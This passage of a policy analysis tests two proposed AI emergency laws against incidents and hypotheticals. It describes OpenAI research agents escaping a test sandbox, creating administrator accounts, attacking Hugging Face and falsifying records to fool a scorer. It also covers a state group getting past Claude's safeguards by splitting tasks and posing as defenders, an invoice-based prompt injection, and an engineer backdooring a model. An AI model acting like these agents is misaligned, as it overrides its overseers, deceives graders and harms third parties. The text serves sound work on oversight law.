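The agents were also following instructions in a sense. They sent one another requests and assignments, and one researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained them to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. A legal test based on whether an agent obeyed instructions would therefore be confusing to apply here, and a test based on whether any person intended the attack would be clearer.

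### Was the attack outside of red-teaming?

The AI Kill Switch Act excludes events in "red-teaming or other structured testing" from its covered incidents. The U.S. House text defines red-teaming as structured testing that is done in a controlled environment, simulates real-world conditions and uses an adversarial method to find flaws. The attack itself was probably not red-teaming, because the agents got out of the environment OpenAI had designed to be controlled, and Hugging Face's servers were never part of that environment.

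OpenAI would have a better argument under "other structured testing." The bill doesn't define that phrase, and it requires a controlled environment only for red-teaming. As far as METR could tell, nearly all, and perhaps all, of the attacking agents had started with ExploitGym tasks. On this reading, the agents' actions would still count as testing however far they strayed from the test, and the bill would exempt the worst testing accidents along with the harmless ones.

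The word "outside" could also refer to where something happens. The drafters presumably wanted to spare companies from reporting misbehavior they had staged, and that purpose doesn't cover an attack on a company that never agreed to take part. A court might well accept this reading, but the Secretary of Homeland Security shouldn't have to issue an emergency order that depends on it. The sponsors could limit the exemption to conduct that stays inside the test environment and affects only systems whose owners have agreed to the test.

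The bill applies more clearly to a much smaller event in May. During a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files it couldn't reach. It tried and failed to break through the software service to get to the internet. Training doesn't clearly count as testing, and the agent was arguably pursuing a goal that OpenAI hadn't intended. OpenAI might therefore have had to report the failed attempt in May but not the successful break-in two months later.

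The bill also might not cover one of the models used in the attack. METR estimates that about 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never offered to customers, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells. OpenAI would qualify as a covered company because of the products it sells. The bill's duties seem to extend to all of its sufficiently expensive systems, but OpenAI could argue that they cover only the systems that bring in revenue.

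The concealment item might not help either. METR found that agents falsified parts of the record of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, always in small trials. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They mainly targeted the scorer, and it's debatable whether a program that grades a test is a "monitoring mechanism."

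### Was it a loss of control?

The FRONTIER Act has no general exemption for tests, so whether an incident during a test must be reported depends mostly on the term "loss of control," which the Act does not define. OpenAI could argue that it kept control because it stopped the ExploitGym runs soon after it began investigating an alert on July 19.

But a company won't use a switch if it doesn't know it needs to. From July 8 the agents had internet access that OpenAI had tried to block, and for more than a week the people responsible for the agents didn't know how they were using it. When OpenAI's staff responded, they had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and they didn't find and shut down the last version of the research model until July 29. This was a temporary loss of control in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't meet the stricter definition in the *International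 AI Safety Report*, because OpenAI regained control without extreme cost.

When OpenAI should have known is harder to settle. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warning signs. On June 27 a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run, but the engineers on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the software service. OpenAI repaired the service and restarted its cyber tests on July 7.

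If the discovery on July 5 was enough for a "reasonable belief" that OpenAI had lost control, the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on July 8, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. If the 72 hours began on July 20, when OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, the report would have been due two days after OpenAI told the public. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood the significance of the agents' messages in early July. The sponsors should specify whether a company "learns" something when its on-call engineers do, or only when its leaders understand it.

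### GTG-1002

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used Claude Code, its coding agent. In a report that November, the company attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labels GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the work. People intervened at perhaps four to six important points in each operation, such as to approve the use of stolen logins or to decide what data to take.

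This was misuse, because the people directing the agent wanted the break-ins. They got past the safeguards by dividing the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own and by telling the model it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. The agent sometimes exaggerated what it had found or reported logins that didn't work, so its operators had to check its results, and a model that followed their wishes more faithfully would have served them better.

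Anthropic spent about ten days investigating the extent of the campaign. It closed accounts as it identified them, warned the affected organizations and worked with the authorities, while Claude stayed available to everyone else. This is good evidence that closing accounts can stop misuse even when an agent carries out most of the operation. But some organizations had already lost data, and the group could open new accounts or move to another model. This description of the campaign also comes from Anthropic itself, which published few technical details that outsiders could check.

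The FRONTIER Act would probably not have required a report, because stealing secrets from a few organizations is unlikely to kill 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property. It's unclear whether four to six approvals count as "meaningful human oversight" of an operation with thousands of steps. If they do, the provision on unsupervised conduct wouldn't apply, and the government would have to treat the agent's work as help with a cyber weapon. The kill switch bill would cover the campaign only if "loss of control" were read very literally, to include any crime a customer persuades an agent to commit.

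In the Hugging Face attack, agents organized the work without any person directing them. In the GTG-1002 attack, human operators chose the targets and approved the important steps. The victims in both cases would have seen much the same activity on their networks, with software working quickly through stolen logins. How much an agent does by itself is therefore a poor guide to whether somebody is misusing it.

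### Four hypothetical cases

**An agent exceeds a criminal's instructions.** A thief tells an agent to copy patient records from a group of hospitals. To keep the staff from noticing, the agent also disables the hospitals' patient monitors, which he never asked it to do, and 12 patients die. The theft is misuse. The deaths are closer to misalignment because nobody intended that part of the attack, though the thief shares the blame. Under the kill switch bill, whether he counts as an operator and how to read "or" don't matter here, because neither he nor the developer intended the agent to touch the monitors. The developer should first close his account, then test whether its agents also go too far for honest customers, since closing one account wouldn't fix that.

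**An outsider plants text that misleads an agent.** A company uses an agent to pay its bills. A fraudster sends an invoice with instructions hidden in the text to send him the money, and the agent follows them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The fraudster is misusing the model, but he has no account with the developer, and the only account to suspend belongs to his victim. To the company, the agent seems to have suddenly stopped obeying. The useful remedies are to filter out the hidden text and to require a person's approval before the agent pays anyone new. A wider suspension might make sense if the same text were working on thousands of agents.

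**A thief runs stolen weights.** A gang copies a model's weights, removes its safeguards and runs it on rented servers to attack water companies. The FRONTIER Act would require the developer to report the theft, but neither bill gives officials a useful order to issue. Shutting down the developer's service would leave the gang's copy running, and the gang would not obey an order from Commerce. The police might be able to get the server company to cut the gang off, so a quick report matters more here than the power to order a shutdown.

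**An employee gives a model hidden aims.** An engineer secretly alters a model's training so that the software it writes for banks contains a weakness he can exploit later. He intends the harm, so this is misuse. But the customers have done nothing wrong and every copy of the model has the same fault, so the developer has to respond as it would to misalignment. It may need to stop the model or return to a version from before the engineer's changes. The FRONTIER Act covers "unauthorized" modification of the weights, but the engineer could say changing weights was his job. A better draft would also cover changes an authorized person makes for an unauthorized purpose.

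If the company's chief executive had ordered the weakness, the developer itself would have intended the harm. A bill that depends only on what the developer intended would not cover this case, even though the banks would need the same protection.

| Case | Whose intention? | Which texts apply? | Which remedy would work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Nobody's, as far as the attack goes | FRONTIER Act: probably a reportable loss of control. Kill switch bill: only if the attack was outside structured testing | Stop the tests and cut network access, then stop the model while the developer looks for the cause |
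| GTG-1002 | The people directing the agent | FRONTIER Act: probably no report. Kill switch bill: only on a very literal reading | Close the accounts and warn the targets |
| Agent exceeds a criminal's instructions | The thief's for the theft, nobody's for the deaths | Kill switch bill: unintended conduct, with 12 deaths. FRONTIER Act: a report only if the developer lost control | Close the account; restrict the agent if it also goes too far for others |
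| Agent misled by planted text | The outsider's | Kill switch bill: unintended conduct if the damage reaches $100 million, or a literal loss of control. FRONTIER Act: theft without oversight, if large enough | Filter the text and limit what the agent can do without approval |
| Stolen weights | The thief's | FRONTIER Act: a report of the theft. Kill switch bill: nothing for the theft alone | Police action and help from the company that rents out the servers |
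| Employee's hidden aims | The employee's | FRONTIER Act: unauthorized modification, if he exceeded his authority. Kill switch bill: probably loss of control | Stop the model or return to an earlier version |

Closing the user's account is the main remedy in only two of the five cases where a person meant harm. In the other three, the person responsible has no account, controls his own copy of the model, or has put the fault into the model.

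### When nobody knows the cause

The table is easy to fill in once everyone knows what happened. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, asking whether the attacker had taken any of its data. Two days later an alert about something else led OpenAI to investigate its own agents.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI learned that it and Hugging Face had been investigating the same incident. OpenAI found Hugging Face logins among the files its agents had collected and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already canceled two of them while responding to the break-in.

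On July 16, an official could have known about the attack on Hugging Face, but not which model had carried it out or whether a person had told it to. The attacker could have been a criminal using a commercial agent, a gang using stolen weights, or a misaligned model. Each possibility would call for a different remedy from a different company.

Identifying OpenAI settled only part of this. The company could say at once that it hadn't intended the attack, but it would take longer to rule out an outsider who had planted instructions or an employee who had tampered with the model. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and used roughly $400,000 worth of computing to analyze them. They published their findings on August 26, more than six weeks after the attack. Their investigation didn't cover how the behavior arose in training, because OpenAI had excluded that question. According to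 The Decoder, METR had called in July, before the investigation began, for deeper investigations of serious incidents that would cover that question, ideally conducted by independent researchers.

Even then, the evidence had weaknesses. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The agents also falsified records. A more capable model might falsify its logs well enough to make its own attack look like a customer's, and a careful criminal might make their attack look like the model's.

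The kill switch bill would require a company to preserve a model's weights and records only after an emergency order. That is too late if the company has spent the previous week rebuilding its systems. A drafter could make the duty apply as soon as a company suspects an incident, which would add little burden and help whatever the cause of the incident.

### A trigger based on harm alone

A bill could let officials act whenever an AI system's conduct kills 10 people or causes $100 million in damage, regardless of who, if anyone, intended the harm. Victims can often show harm before anyone can explain it, and companies couldn't argue about the meaning of "unintended" while the harm continued.

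A harm trigger lets officials act only after the harm has occurred. On the public evidence, neither the Hugging Face intrusion nor GTG-1002 came near its thresholds, so officials could not have acted under it in either case. Lowering the thresholds would cover many ordinary crimes by users. The trigger also doesn't specify what officials should do next. In the stolen-weights case, it would let the government shut down the one set of copies that wasn't causing harm.

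Harm alone works better as a reason to open an investigation or require a report. Officials could also fall back on it in disasters the drafters did not foresee, as long as they still had to show that an order would prevent further harm.

### Separate tracks for each risk

A drafter could instead write two sets of rules. The rules for misuse would call for closing accounts and improving safeguards, and would allow a shutdown only above a high threshold. The rules for misalignment would let officials stop a model before it had hurt anyone. Separate rules would reflect real differences between the risks, and companies would know in advance what to expect.

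But someone has to choose the track first, often when the least is known. The company would usually hold the best evidence, and it would have a strong reason to blame a user if that led to a milder order. The tracks also fail in some cases where the cause is clear. The engineer's sabotage would go on the misuse track, although closing accounts can't fix it. So would the hidden text in the invoice, where the account belongs to the victim.

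To help with the missing evidence, the law could presume that an attack by an agent was due to misalignment until the company showed that a person had directed it. Anthropic could probably have shown this for GTG-1002 within days, because it had the users' prompts. But the presumption would be unfair to a developer whose weights had been stolen, because the evidence would be on the thief's servers.

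### A remedy chosen by what can be controlled

The remaining approach starts with what someone can switch off. Officials would ask who runs the harmful copies, which accounts are using them, and what networks and tools they can reach. They would then order the narrowest measure that would stop the harm. Officials can usually learn these facts before they can establish anyone's intent, and this approach gives a sensible first step in all six cases. Both bills partly support it, since each allows orders that stop short of a full shutdown.

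It doesn't settle when the power should begin, so it still needs a trigger. It can also lead officials to fix whatever is easiest to reach without addressing the cause. OpenAI did something like this in early July, when it took the damaged service offline, closed the weaknesses it knew about and restarted its tests, but didn't correct the agents' tendency to break out of the environment. Within a day or so, agents had found another way out.

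Stopping only the model wouldn't have been enough either, because on July 19 agents running on a different internal model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI had to deal with the models, the leftover files and the network together.

The best draft would probably base the first remedy on what can be controlled and address the cause later. The trigger could be an act that can be established from logs or victims' reports, such as an agent entering a system without the owner's permission or continuing after being told to stop. If no such act could be established, serious harm could still trigger the order. The first order would be brief and limited in scope. To get it lifted, the company would have to show that it had dealt with the cause, either by closing accounts and repairing its safeguards after misuse or by correcting or containing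 the model's behavior after misalignment.

An official who acts before the cause is known will sometimes restrict the wrong company, which is a reason to begin with measures that are easy to reverse. If the suspicion were wrong, cutting some agents off from the internet for three days would be annoying but would do far less damage than taking a model away from every hospital and bank that uses it.
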